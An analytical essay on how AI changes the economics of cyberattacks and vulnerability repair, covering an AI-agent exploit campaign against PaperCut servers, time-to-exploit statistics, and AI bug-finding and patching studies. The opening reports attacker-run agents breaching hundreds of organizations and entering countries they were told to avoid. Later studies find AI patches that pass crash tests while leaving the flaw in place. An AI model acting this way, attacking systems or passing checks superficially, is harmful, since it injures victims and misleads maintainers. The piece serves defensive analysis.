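PaperCut published a security advisory on August 27, 2026. Four days later, an attacker who probably spoke Russian began using AI agents to develop exploits for two flaws in its software. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model inside OpenAI's Codex, a tool for running coding agents. Starting from an empty workspace, they broke into their first real victim in just under four hours and had full control of its network about two hours later. When the main campaign began the next morning, hundreds of agents got into 11 organizations in 26 seconds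 and 78 in the first hour. By the end of the following day, they had broken into at least 440 servers belonging to 395 identified organizations in 48 countries.

Even if the whole operation had cost $50,000, that would be only about $127 per organization. Many of the victims were organizations that attackers had once mostly ignored. Schools and other educational institutions owned 204 of the 440 servers, probably because so many of them use PaperCut. At one American high school, the attacker went from first access to full control of the network in seven minutes.

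But the attacker got much less out of most victims. The agents collected login credentials from 280 of the servers and deeper system secrets from 147, and they gained full control of the network at only 12 organizations. Gaining full control took between 5 and 144 minutes once the agents had started, but they sometimes started only after a delay of days, which GreyNoise attributes to the attacker's inaction. This suggests that break-ins had become so cheap that the attacker had more than it could use, like the ransomware gang in the earlier example that had too few negotiators.

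Better defenses may explain some of the difference. GreyNoise reports that a filtering service stopped at least one attack, and concludes that ordinary precautions still help. It could not tell how many of the remaining organizations would have resisted if the attacker had continued. It also did not know whether the attacker planned to steal data, demand ransoms or pass the access to someone else, so the campaign does not show that AI has made the last stage of an attack cheaper.

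The attacker had told the agents to avoid 28 countries, starting with Russia and China, but they still broke into 20 servers in eight of them. Criminals who worry about the police at home may therefore want a person to watch for such mistakes, which would bring back some of the labor that automation had saved.

### The work that people still do

Deceiving people over the telephone still takes human labor. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, found that voice phishing was the second most common way in among the break-ins it investigated in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Voice phishing accounted for 11 percent of cases where investigators could identify the route. Email phishing, which is much easier to automate, had fallen to 6 percent.

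Criminals and state hackers have begun using language models to write tailored messages that build trust over time, in place of mass emails. Such messages used to be worth the effort only for a few valuable targets.

Some stages of an attack became faster with little help from AI. Criminal groups often divide the work, with one breaking in and another carrying out the extortion. The median time between the break-in and the handover to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This happened mostly because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in, instead of selling the access on a forum afterwards.

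In *AI Hype vs. Reality*, Recorded Future judges that AI tools for finding and exploiting flaws still work best in the hands of skilled operators. The RAND results suggest that this is changing quickly for simple, undefended targets. There is much less evidence of savings in the later work of negotiating with victims and laundering payments, which was already a bottleneck for many criminals.

### How an attack can come before the patch

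Time to exploit is the time from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first use in an attack. Mandiant's average was 63 days for 2018–19, 32 days for 2021–22 and 5 days for 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant*. The average then fell to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025.

The average is negative because attackers use some flaws before a patch exists. If an attack begins 30 days before the patch, the time to exploit is −30 days. A few such cases can outweigh many attacks that begin after the patch. Suppose attackers first exploit nine flaws ten days after their patches, and a tenth 160 days before its patch. The average is (90 − 160)/10, or −7 days, even though defenders had ten days to install nine of the ten patches. So an average of −7 days does not mean that patching is usually too late.

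The result also depends heavily on which flaws the researchers count. The great majority of flaws are never attacked, so they have no time to exploit and are left out. CPO Magazine notes that Mandiant's 2023 sample included only flaws with reliable observations, and that some of the dates were still estimates. Recent years can also look faster than they were, because the data don't yet include flaws that attackers will first exploit a year or two from now. Comparisons between years are fair only if researchers waited about equally long after each year before calculating its average.

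Other figures for the same year are very different. The Zero Day Clock project, which measures the time from public disclosure to the first detected attack, had an average of 21.5 days for 2025, according to IT Brief New Zealand. By July 2026, its average had fallen to −8 hours, meaning that the first detected attack came before disclosure on average. VulnCheck, a firm that tracks exploited flaws, measures from the day a flaw's CVE (its entry in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities) appears. Its median was 120 days for 2025 and 80 days for the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers have only recently begun to use, which raises its figure.

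The full spread, from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), is more informative than any of these averages.

| Time from CVE publication to first known attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1–31 days | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32–365 days | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| 1–2 years | 10.4% | 11.3% |
| 2–4 years | 13.2% | 7.5% |
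| More than 4 years | 12.6% | 11.1% |

The share of flaws that attackers used by the day of publication fell, but the share they first used within the next month rose sharply. That second group had 75 flaws in six months, compared with 80 in all of 2025. One would expect this if AI had so far helped attackers more with exploiting flaws others had disclosed than with finding new ones.

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) supports this interpretation. According to Greig (2026), Google attributes the growth in exploitation during 2026 to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws rather than to a surge in new zero-days. Google suggests that attackers may find it easier to have AI compare a program before and after a patch than to search for an unknown flaw. In one case, a research company's AI agent discovered a serious flaw in software from the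 security vendor BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so by the seventh day.

AI cannot explain most of the long decline in Mandiant's average, because 58 days of the 70-day drop had already happened by 2023, before AI agents could do much of this work. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) writes that Mandiant did not regard breaches in 2025 as the direct result of AI, and that the vast majority still came from human and systemic failures. That judgment predates the PaperCut campaign. By November 2026, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described a shift by attackers toward autonomous attacks.

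### More flaws, but how many more attacks?

Most of the available counts suggest that the number of exploited flaws has risen more slowly than the number of known ones. If AI had made every flaw cheap to exploit, the two should have risen at about the same rate. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports an analysis by Talos, Cisco's threat research unit. Published CVEs rose 105 percent in a year, while additions to the list of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rose 37 percent.

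VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) shows a similar gap. In the first half of 2026, 495 flaws had their first evidence of exploitation, equal to 1.4 percent of the CVEs published in that period, down from 1.9 percent a year earlier. Recorded Future explains that the share is so small because attackers do not need every flaw and prefer the few that work reliably, affect widely used software and are worth the effort of building an exploit.

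The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall while the number of exploited flaws rises. If published flaws increase by 105 percent and exploited flaws by 37 percent, the exploited share falls by a third, but defenders face 37 percent more flaws that attackers are known to use. The lists also count flaws rather than victims. The PaperCut campaign used two new flaws to break into 395 organizations, and it would have added the same number of flaws to a list if it had broken into only one.

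The lists differ greatly in size. For the first half of 2026, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counts 239 exploited flaws on the firm's own list and 82 on CISA's, compared with VulnCheck's 495. Their growth rates also differ. VulnCheck's monthly count was only about 12 percent higher than in 2025. Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so its monthly rate rose about 67 percent. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's growth as almost 100 percent, presumably for a different comparison. Exploitation has clearly increased, but no one has a precise measure of how much.

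Delays in reporting make the gap look larger than it is. CISA adds a flaw to its list of exploited flaws only when it has evidence of an attack, and the attack may come months after the flaw is published. In VulnCheck's data for early 2026, attackers had used about 39 percent of the exploited flaws within 31 days of publication. Many flaws from the surge in the second half of the year have therefore had little time to reach any list.

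Microsoft's October 2026 patch release covered 1,415 flaws, and Talos knew of only one that attackers had exploited. But Talos published that count on October 13, the day of the release, so the count could include only attacks that had begun before the patches came out. The September count, with three flaws known to be exploited out of 975, has the same limitation if Talos also made it on release day.

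VulnCheck also found evidence of exploitation for only 14 (1.3 percent) of 1,061 flaws that researchers had discovered with AI tools. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the firm, argues that so far AI is more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. The figure suggests that attackers are not especially drawn to flaws that researchers find and report. It is much weaker evidence about flaws that attackers find with AI, because attackers rarely explain how they found them.

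### Stolen passwords and old flaws

Many attackers don't need a new flaw. In the break-ins that the security firm Rapid7 investigated in 2025, the most common route was a valid account without a second proof of identity, at 44 percent, compared with 25 percent for exploits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026). Mandiant found a higher share for exploits, 32 percent, but SecurityWeek reports that it was only 6 percent in attacks on cloud services, where voice phishing was the most common route at 23 percent and stolen credentials accounted for 16 percent. The firms have different clients, so neither set of figures represents all attacks. Still, cheaper exploits would leave a large share of these break-ins unaffected.

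Old flaws also remain useful to attackers. Talos found that more than a third of the flaws under active attack in 2026 dated from 2025 or earlier. In some of the PaperCut break-ins, the attacker gained full control of the network through two 2021 flaws that the victims had never patched. AI makes it cheaper to check each network for old unpatched flaws, so a flaw that was once not worth an attacker's time may become worth using years after its patch came out.

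Attackers can also use cheap exploits to steal passwords for later attacks. The PaperCut attacker collected credentials from 280 servers. Unless the affected organizations replace those credentials, someone could use them to log in long after PaperCut is patched.

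## How much cheaper has AI made finding and fixing flaws?

Before a patch can protect anyone, someone has to spot a possible flaw, confirm that it is real, judge how much harm it could do and write a fix. The software's maintainers then have to review and release the fix. AI has cut the cost of searching for flaws the most. It can also draft a fix for a few dollars, but people still do much of the work of checking whether reports and fixes are right.

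AI has quickly become better at finding flaws. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, language models found under 20 percent of them at the beginning of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). But a test score is little help in estimating what it costs to remove a flaw from real software.

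### The cost of a confirmed flaw

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, separate the cost of producing suspicions from the cost of checking them. Suppose a search produces N reports, and a share π of them turn out to be genuine vulnerabilities. If the search costs C_G and checking all the reports costs C_V, then

cost per validated finding = (C_G + C_V) / (πN).

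Searches that find nothing add to C_G, and false alarms add to C_V.

In one campaign, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview a thousand times for under $20,000 in total and got several dozen findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most about $417 to $833. The run that found the best-known flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, cost under $50, but no one could have predicted which run would succeed. These figures cover only the search. Anthropic did not publish how many hours people spent checking the results, or how many findings were duplicates or harmless.

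An earlier search of the Firefox browser gives a better idea of how much checking the reports need. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to scan nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of those as high severity. So π was 19.6 percent, or about five reports for each accepted vulnerability.

Anthropic did not disclose the cost of this search either, so Pesoli and colleagues use illustrative figures. A search costing $5,000 to $20,000 would come to $227 to $909 per accepted flaw. If an expert paid $100 to $250 an hour took half an hour to two hours to check each report, checking would add $255 to $2,545 per accepted flaw. The total would be roughly $480 to $3,450, and checking could easily cost more than the search.

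Proving that a flaw is dangerous costs extra. In the same project, several hundred attempts to build exploits cost about $4,000 and produced two crude ones, which worked only in a test environment with some of the browser's protections removed. Attackers need a working exploit, but defenders can often fix a flaw without building one. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that its engineers generally rate a flaw by the kind of crash it causes and assume that someone could exploit the serious kinds with enough effort, because they would rather spend the time fixing more flaws.

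### From a confirmed flaw to an accepted fix

To get from a validated finding to an accepted fix, Pesoli and colleagues add two more costs. C_R is the cost of preparing the patch, along with tests and an explanation of what it changes. C_T is the cost to maintainers of setting priorities, reviewing the patch and releasing it. This gives

cost per accepted fix = (C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T) / (πN).

They found no public figures for C_R or C_T. Suppose the Firefox search cost $10,000, checking took an hour per report, and each of the 22 flaws took eight hours to fix and four to review and release. At $150 an hour, the costs would be as follows.

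| Step | Total | Per accepted fix |
|---|---|---|
| Search | $10,000 | $455 |
| Checking 112 reports | $16,800 | $764 |
| Writing and testing fixes | $26,400 | $1,200 |
| Review and release | $13,200 | $600 |
| All steps | $66,400 | $3,018 |

If searching for flaws became free, the cost per fix would fall by only 15 percent, to $2,564. If nine in ten reports were also correct, it would fall to $1,967. If AI also wrote every fix perfectly at no cost, each fix would still cost $767, about a quarter of the original cost, mostly for review and release.

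The formula also assumes that maintainers fix every validated flaw. If they fix only half, the search and checking costs per fix double.

Searching for flaws and dealing with the results often fall to different people. Anyone can pay for a search and send the results to a project unchecked, leaving the maintainers to sort out the false alarms. This is an externality like those that make organizations underinvest in security, but here the person causing it is trying to help. Pesoli and colleagues argue that whoever runs the search should also pay to validate the findings and prepare fixes before contacting the maintainers.

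### How Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in a month

Mozilla released about 20 to 30 security fixes for Firefox each month in 2025. The number rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, and then to 423 in April. Mythos Preview found 271 of the April flaws, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third by older methods. Mozilla's AI searches therefore accounted for roughly 345 of the 423.

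Mozilla's early experiments, with models such as GPT-4, produced too many false alarms to be practical. Those models only read the code and pointed out what looked wrong. In the newer system, an agent can write and run a test, then drop any suspected flaw it cannot reproduce. Mozilla runs many of these agents at once on temporary virtual machines and assigns each one a file to search.

Mozilla built the system on its existing equipment for fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see if it crashes. It also connected the system to its process for handling security bugs, which removes duplicates, ranks the flaws and tracks each one until a fix is released. Other projects could reuse the agents, but Mozilla says this surrounding process has to be specific to each project.

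More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and others ranked flaws, tested fixes and managed releases. If their combined work equaled that of 100 people for one 40-hour week, each fix would have taken about nine and a half hours and cost around $1,400 at $150 an hour. The April total was about 17 times the usual monthly number, but each fix was not necessarily 17 times cheaper.

The jump suggests that before 2026, Mozilla's fixes were held back more by a shortage of known flaws than by a shortage of engineers. Otherwise, cheaper searches would mostly have produced a longer list of unfixed flaws. But Mozilla says its staff worked long days for several months, so they may not be able to keep up this pace.

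The total is also a poor measure of how many attacks the fixes prevented. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Even a high-severity flaw is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because an attacker has to combine it with others to get through several layers of protection.

### Can AI write the patch?

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set an early baseline with its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build systems that find and patch flaws automatically. It announced the results in August 2025. The contest used 63 artificial flaws, written by hand so that models could not remember the fixes. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of two agents, Claude Code and one from Team Atlanta, a contestant. Both could pass every automatic check, but 16 to 38 percent of their patches still made the program behave incorrectly.

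Newer agents do very well on simple tests. Shen and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, 300 known flaws to patch and up to $5 to spend on each. It passed 97.3 percent of the tests, each of which checked only whether one input that used to crash the program still did.

A patch can stop a crash without removing the flaw. In one case, part of the programming language mruby packed a function's arguments incorrectly, and another part crashed while reading them. The developers corrected the packing, while the agent added a check at the point of the crash. The agent's patch stopped that crash but left other functions vulnerable to the same mistake.

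PatchBench is a set of 213 harder tasks that test for this problem. The three strongest agents stopped the original crash more than 97 percent of the time. When Shen and colleagues tried other inputs that triggered the same flaw, 75 to 82 percent of the patches stopped those too. When they also checked that the program still worked properly, only about half passed. There were 67 tasks that none of the 11 agents solved, and extra spending stopped helping well before the limit.

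These results probably understate how well AI patches a typical flaw. PatchBench includes only flaws whose correct fix lies outside the functions involved in the crash, and only 92 of the 300 flaws in the simpler test met that condition. Wheeler (2026), in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, says AI can be especially good at fixing flaws confined to a few adjacent lines, once someone has identified what needs fixing.

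Results were somewhat better on a wider selection of flaws. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects, along with tests that the projects' developers had written for the real fixes. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, patches from the newest of three Claude models stopped the crash about 90 percent of the time but passed the developers' tests only about 61 percent.

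One of these bugs was in a PHP function that makes lists of numbers. A patch could stop the crash by rejecting certain mixtures of numbers and text, but PHP is supposed to accept some of those mixtures. Other patches may fail a developer's test only because they handle an unusual input differently, so 39 percent only approximates the share that would have been harmful.

*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet), a study by the password company 1Password, found much lower success rates on six recent flaws that required changes in several places. Only 26.0 percent of 6,080 AI-written patches fully fixed the flaw without materially changing how the program behaved, while 53.9 percent failed to fix it, introduced a new one, or both (Tarre 2026, *AI patches fail to fix flaws, 1Password study finds*).

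Wheeler describes a later review that criticized this study because some of the study's instructions told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test their work. The reviewers found that 86 percent of the patches they counted blocked the supplied exploit, but acknowledged that blocking one exploit is not a full repair. The 26 percent is therefore a poor estimate of what a well-run agent could do, even on complex flaws.

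Whether an AI draft saves labor depends on how long it takes to review. Suppose a share p of drafts are correct, and a reviewer needs r hours to judge each one. Getting a correct patch then takes r/p hours of review on average. If a person would need w hours to write a correct patch, and someone still has to review it, the total is w + r. AI saves labor when

r(1 − p)/p < w.

If half the drafts are correct, AI saves labor as long as a patch takes less time to review than to write. In the earlier example, where writing takes eight hours and review takes four, AI reduces the total from 12 hours to eight. If only 26 percent of drafts are correct, the total rises to more than 15 hours, and the team would save time by writing the patch itself.

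Mierczuk and colleagues argue that for complex flaws, judging a patch often takes at least as much understanding as writing one. If so, AI would have to get more than half of its patches right to save any labor. Reviewers also miss some bad patches, and a patch that only hides a flaw can be worse than none because people stop looking for the flaw.

### Where the work piles up

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview so they could search important software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and pays outside security firms to check many of the findings. It publishes a running count of these findings, which stood as follows on November 2 (Anthropic 2026).

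| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Of the reported flaws, 3,225 went directly to maintainers without outside review, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Only 1,862 went through the firms first, which leaves more than 4,000 findings that the firms had confirmed but Anthropic had not reported. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report them all. So there are backlogs in review, reporting and patching.

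VulnCheck counted far fewer fixes than Anthropic's total of 629. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the firm counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The ledger lists individual findings and keeps most details secret until a waiting period ends, which may explain much of the difference. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also says that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and November. Anthropic's own total rose by 208 over about the same period.

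*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) identifies 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. This is better evidence of harmful delay than the jump in duplicates from 2 to 1,670, which VulnCheck also treats as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the jump doesn't show that other people found the same flaws.

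Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched only 12 percent of the reported flaws. Openwall's (2026) copy of that count shows 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched by May 22. Over the next five months, maintainers patched a little over three flaws a day, at about the same pace before and after early September, while the number of reported but unpatched flaws tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. At that patching pace, clearing them would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported no more.

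Some of these reports were recent, and Anthropic may not know about every patch. But maintainers do seem to be overloaded. Anthropic says in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. It also says that high- or critical-severity flaws take two weeks to patch on average, but that average excludes flaws that hadn't yet been patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

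The reports may also be less useful to maintainers than Anthropic's figures suggest. The outside firms judged 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed to be real, but this includes flaws that were already known or that maintainers would choose not to fix. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as high or critical severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent of the same flaws.

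In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects free scans through OSS Scanner. According to VulnCheck, curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had received 34 reports. Its maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to judge the other nine. They had thus confirmed 24 percent of the reports they had judged, close to the rate in the first Firefox search. This is only one project, but it suggests that maintainers can still have many reports to reject even when a high share describe technically real bugs.

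### Companies that fix their own code

Companies with their own engineers have patched flaws much faster than open-source projects. Anthropic reports that customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans code and suggests fixes, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, or about 100 a day. Anthropic attributes the faster pace mainly to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who have to coordinate with whoever reported the flaw. Companies may also have fixed the easier flaws first. SecurityWeek notes that a person still has to approve each fix before deployment.

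Large software companies have also released far more patches. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reported that Microsoft's October release fixed more flaws than the company had fixed in any earlier full year, and that Microsoft credited language models for the volume. Anthropic's ledger includes none of these fixes. It covers only open-source software (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026), so it omits the flaws that Project Glasswing's partners find and quietly patch in their own products, and is a poor measure of the whole project.

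Microsoft's total shows that a company with enough staff and control over its own code can release fixes on a very large scale, though each fix still has to reach users. The total does not show what a fix costs Microsoft or how many known flaws remain unfixed.

### What companies pay for reports

If reports are plentiful and review is scarce, companies should pay less for a bare suspicion and more for a report that saves their engineers time. Pesoli and colleagues expect rewards to shift toward reports that include a reliable test, an explanation of the danger and a suggested patch.

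Google shows early signs of this. In April 2026 it changed its rewards for flaws in Android and Chrome to favor the types of report it found most useful. Its bounty programs paid out more than $17 million in 2025, a record and over 40 percent more than in 2024. But that increase does not show whether the price per report is rising or falling, because Google could have received more good reports, paid more for each one, or both.

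Pesoli and colleagues do not expect the price of working exploits for well-protected devices to fall to the cost of running a model, because cheaper searches lower only part of the cost of producing them. In 2024 a broker called Crowdfense reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days. Its buyers want secret, reliable access to the device, which usually requires several flaws that work together.

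### A temporary backlog or a lasting limit?

Maintainers may be working through a backlog of flaws that built up over decades. Cisco Talos expects a surge of patches as AI uncovers old errors, followed by better software as automated review catches new ones before release. Mozilla plans to have its agents check each change as it enters Firefox's code. A flaw caught at that stage needs no separate security release, and the engineer who wrote the code probably still remembers how it works.

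Alternatively, review may remain scarce. Pesoli and colleagues argue that cheaper searches produce more reports without giving maintainers more time to handle them. The tests of patch writing give this view some support. Le and colleagues found that newer models were much better at stopping crashes but only slightly better at passing developers' tests. On PatchBench, spending more money did not help.

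Models could also take over more of the review. Mozilla's false alarms became manageable once agents could test whether the flaws they suspected were real, and agents could test their own patches in a similar way. But the most demanding checks in these studies rely on an existing correct fix, which no one has for a newly discovered flaw. Shen and colleagues compared each patched program with one that had the right fix, and Le and colleagues used tests written for the real fix.

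An agent could still test a patch on many inputs that trigger the flaw. On PatchBench, this would reject some bad patches, but roughly a third of the patches that passed would still be wrong. Catching those would require knowing what the program was supposed to do.

The evidence so far fits a temporary backlog better at companies like Mozilla and Microsoft, which have been able to put more people on the work and release many more fixes. In open-source projects that depend on a few volunteers, it suggests that the problem is limited capacity for review, which cheaper searches make worse. This evidence covers only about five months, and better models or more help for maintainers could change the picture.

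Maintainers can also reduce the number of patches they need to review by blocking a whole type of attack at once. Outside researchers had repeatedly found ways to escape one of Firefox's protective barriers by tampering with objects that more privileged code relied on. Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default instead of fixing each case separately. When its engineers later read the logs of their AI searches, they found that the change had blocked many attempts at the same kind of escape.

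## Will software run out of flaws to find?

Fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if attackers would otherwise have found it and had nothing else to use. If a program has only a few flaws that anyone can find, enough fixes could leave attackers with none. If it has thousands, attackers who lose one can look for another, so the money spent on each fix buys little safety.

Suppose attackers need only one flaw to break into a system and cause a $1 million loss, and they have a chance r of finding each flaw within a year, independently of the others. If the system has n flaws, the chance that they find at least one is 1 − (1 − r)^n, and fixing one flaw lowers that chance by r(1 − r)^(n−1). The table shows how much expected loss the fixes prevent. The rates of 5.7 and 12.7 percent come from studies described below, and 50 percent is hypothetical.

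| Fixes | r = 5.7% | r = 12.7% | r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only flaw | $57,000 | $127,000 | $500,000 |
| One flaw out of ten | $33,600 | $37,400 | $1,000 |
| All ten flaws | $444,000 | $743,000 | $999,000 |

When a system has only one flaw, the value of fixing it rises in proportion to the chance that attackers will find it. If a system has ten flaws and attackers have a 50 percent chance of finding each, fixing only one is almost worthless because they will nearly always find another, but fixing all ten prevents almost the whole loss. The last few fixes are therefore worth far more than the first few. Gordon and Loeb's 37 percent ceiling can fail in cases like this.

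### Did older software run out of flaws?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla made an early attempt to measure whether software runs out of flaws. He reasoned that if people were using up the flaws in a program, they should find new ones more and more slowly. He took 1,391 flaws from a public database and estimated the age of each from the release date of the earliest version it affected.

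Rescorla found no reliable decline in the rate at which people found flaws in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. When he grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the software, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Pooling all the data exaggerated any decline, because newer programs could not yet have old flaws. Even with that exaggeration, people took about two and a half years to find half of the flaws. Rescorla concluded that the supply of undiscovered flaws might not be shrinking at all.

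His database often had the wrong dates and versions. In *Milk or Wine*, a 2006 study, Ozment and Schechter dated flaws by hand from the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They counted 140 flaws over seven and a half years, 87 of which had been there since the start. People found 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the study and 28 in the second. Only one of the seven statistical models the researchers tried fitted the data. It put the share of old flaws already found at 67.6 percent, which would leave about 42. But progress was slow, and it took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old flaws.

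In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox, up to 2020. They found that both had become more secure with age.

None of these studies could fully separate a shortage of flaws from a shortage of people looking for them. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found that the number of people writing security fixes for Mozilla's software and the web server Tomcat rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A year with few fixes may therefore mean only that fewer people were working on security.

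Firefox itself is the best reason for caution. By Shi and colleagues' measure, it had been getting more secure for years, yet Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in one month once it had better AI tools. People had probably found many of the flaws they could with the methods and budgets of the time, but others remained.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

If attackers and defenders often find the same flaws, fixing them is worth more. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment looked at Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which credited outsiders with reporting 182 flaws. For 14 of them, or 7.7 percent, he confirmed that at least two people had found the flaw independently before Microsoft released the patch. The true rate was probably higher, because Microsoft may not have credited everyone.

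*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), examined a rare collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. It estimated that the flaws behind these exploits stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average. About a quarter became public within a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical stockpile, outsiders would find and disclose 5.7 percent of the flaws within a year. The share was only 0.87 percent after 90 days and 40 percent after 14 years, according to CyberScoop.

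Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher rate among more than 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered only if two different parties had reported it, and 12.7 percent of the flaws met that test. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome and 21.9 percent for Android. For both, more than 60 percent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, so a vendor that takes several months to patch a flaw gives others time to find it too.

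The studies' results probably differ so much because they cover different kinds of flaw. The exploits in RAND's collection came from skilled professionals who had reason to prefer flaws that others would miss. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported, often for a reward, in products that many others were searching at the same time. Several people might find an obvious flaw in a popular browser within a week, while a subtle one could stay secret for a decade.

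RAND's figures also measure only how often flaws became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the main worry is a rival government finding flaws and keeping them secret.

### When both sides use similar models

Rescorla assumed that people find flaws more or less at random. In a 2004 email exchange with Rescorla, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that the bugs he found were the ones others were likely to find. Ozment suggested that people find the same flaws partly because they use similar tools. AI could make this effect much stronger, since thousands of attackers and defenders may use the same few models.

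There is little direct evidence of how much different models' findings overlap. According to a Hacker News passage that apparently quotes OpenAI, the company's Codex Security tool independently identified patterns matching four of six flaws that maintainers later fixed in dnsmasq, a common networking program. That 67 percent overlap is far above the older rates, but six flaws in one program are a tiny sample, and the comparison does not show that another model had found them. A matching pattern may also be less specific than a confirmed flaw.

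If two thirds is nonetheless about right, a defender who searches first could remove most of the flaws an attacker with a similar model would find. If the attacker would have found 80 flaws, about 27 would remain, and the attacker may need only one. The defender also has to finish the repairs before the attacker searches. Some vendors seem well placed to do this. Google itself reported 401 of the 433 flaws it fixed in one Chrome update, according to Claims Journal's *AI Finding Twice as Many Cyber Flaws in 2026* (2026). Open-source maintainers, who had patched only 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, are in a much weaker position.

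High overlap between searches can also make flaws look scarcer than they are. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then checking how many of a second catch have marks. The same method works for flaws. If one search finds 100, another finds 80, and 40 appear in both, the estimated total is 100 × 80 / 40, or 200. The estimate is reliable only if the searches are independent. Two similar models might find the same easy flaws and miss thousands of others. A different model, or next year's version of either one, could find those.

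Overlap matters for another reason, which is that publishing a patch tells attackers about the flaw. Rescorla compared the cost of publishing with the cost of keeping quiet. Let C_pub be the losses from attacks after a flaw becomes public, mostly on systems without the patch, and C_priv the extra losses if attackers find the flaw first and exploit it in secret. If p is the chance that attackers will find it on their own, publishing reduces expected losses when

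p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If p is 40 percent, as in RAND's data after 14 years, secret attacks would have to do more than 1.5 times as much damage as public ones to justify publishing a flaw. Rescorla thought this unlikely, because defenders would soon notice heavy use of a secret flaw. If p is two thirds, secret attacks need to do only half as much damage as public ones.

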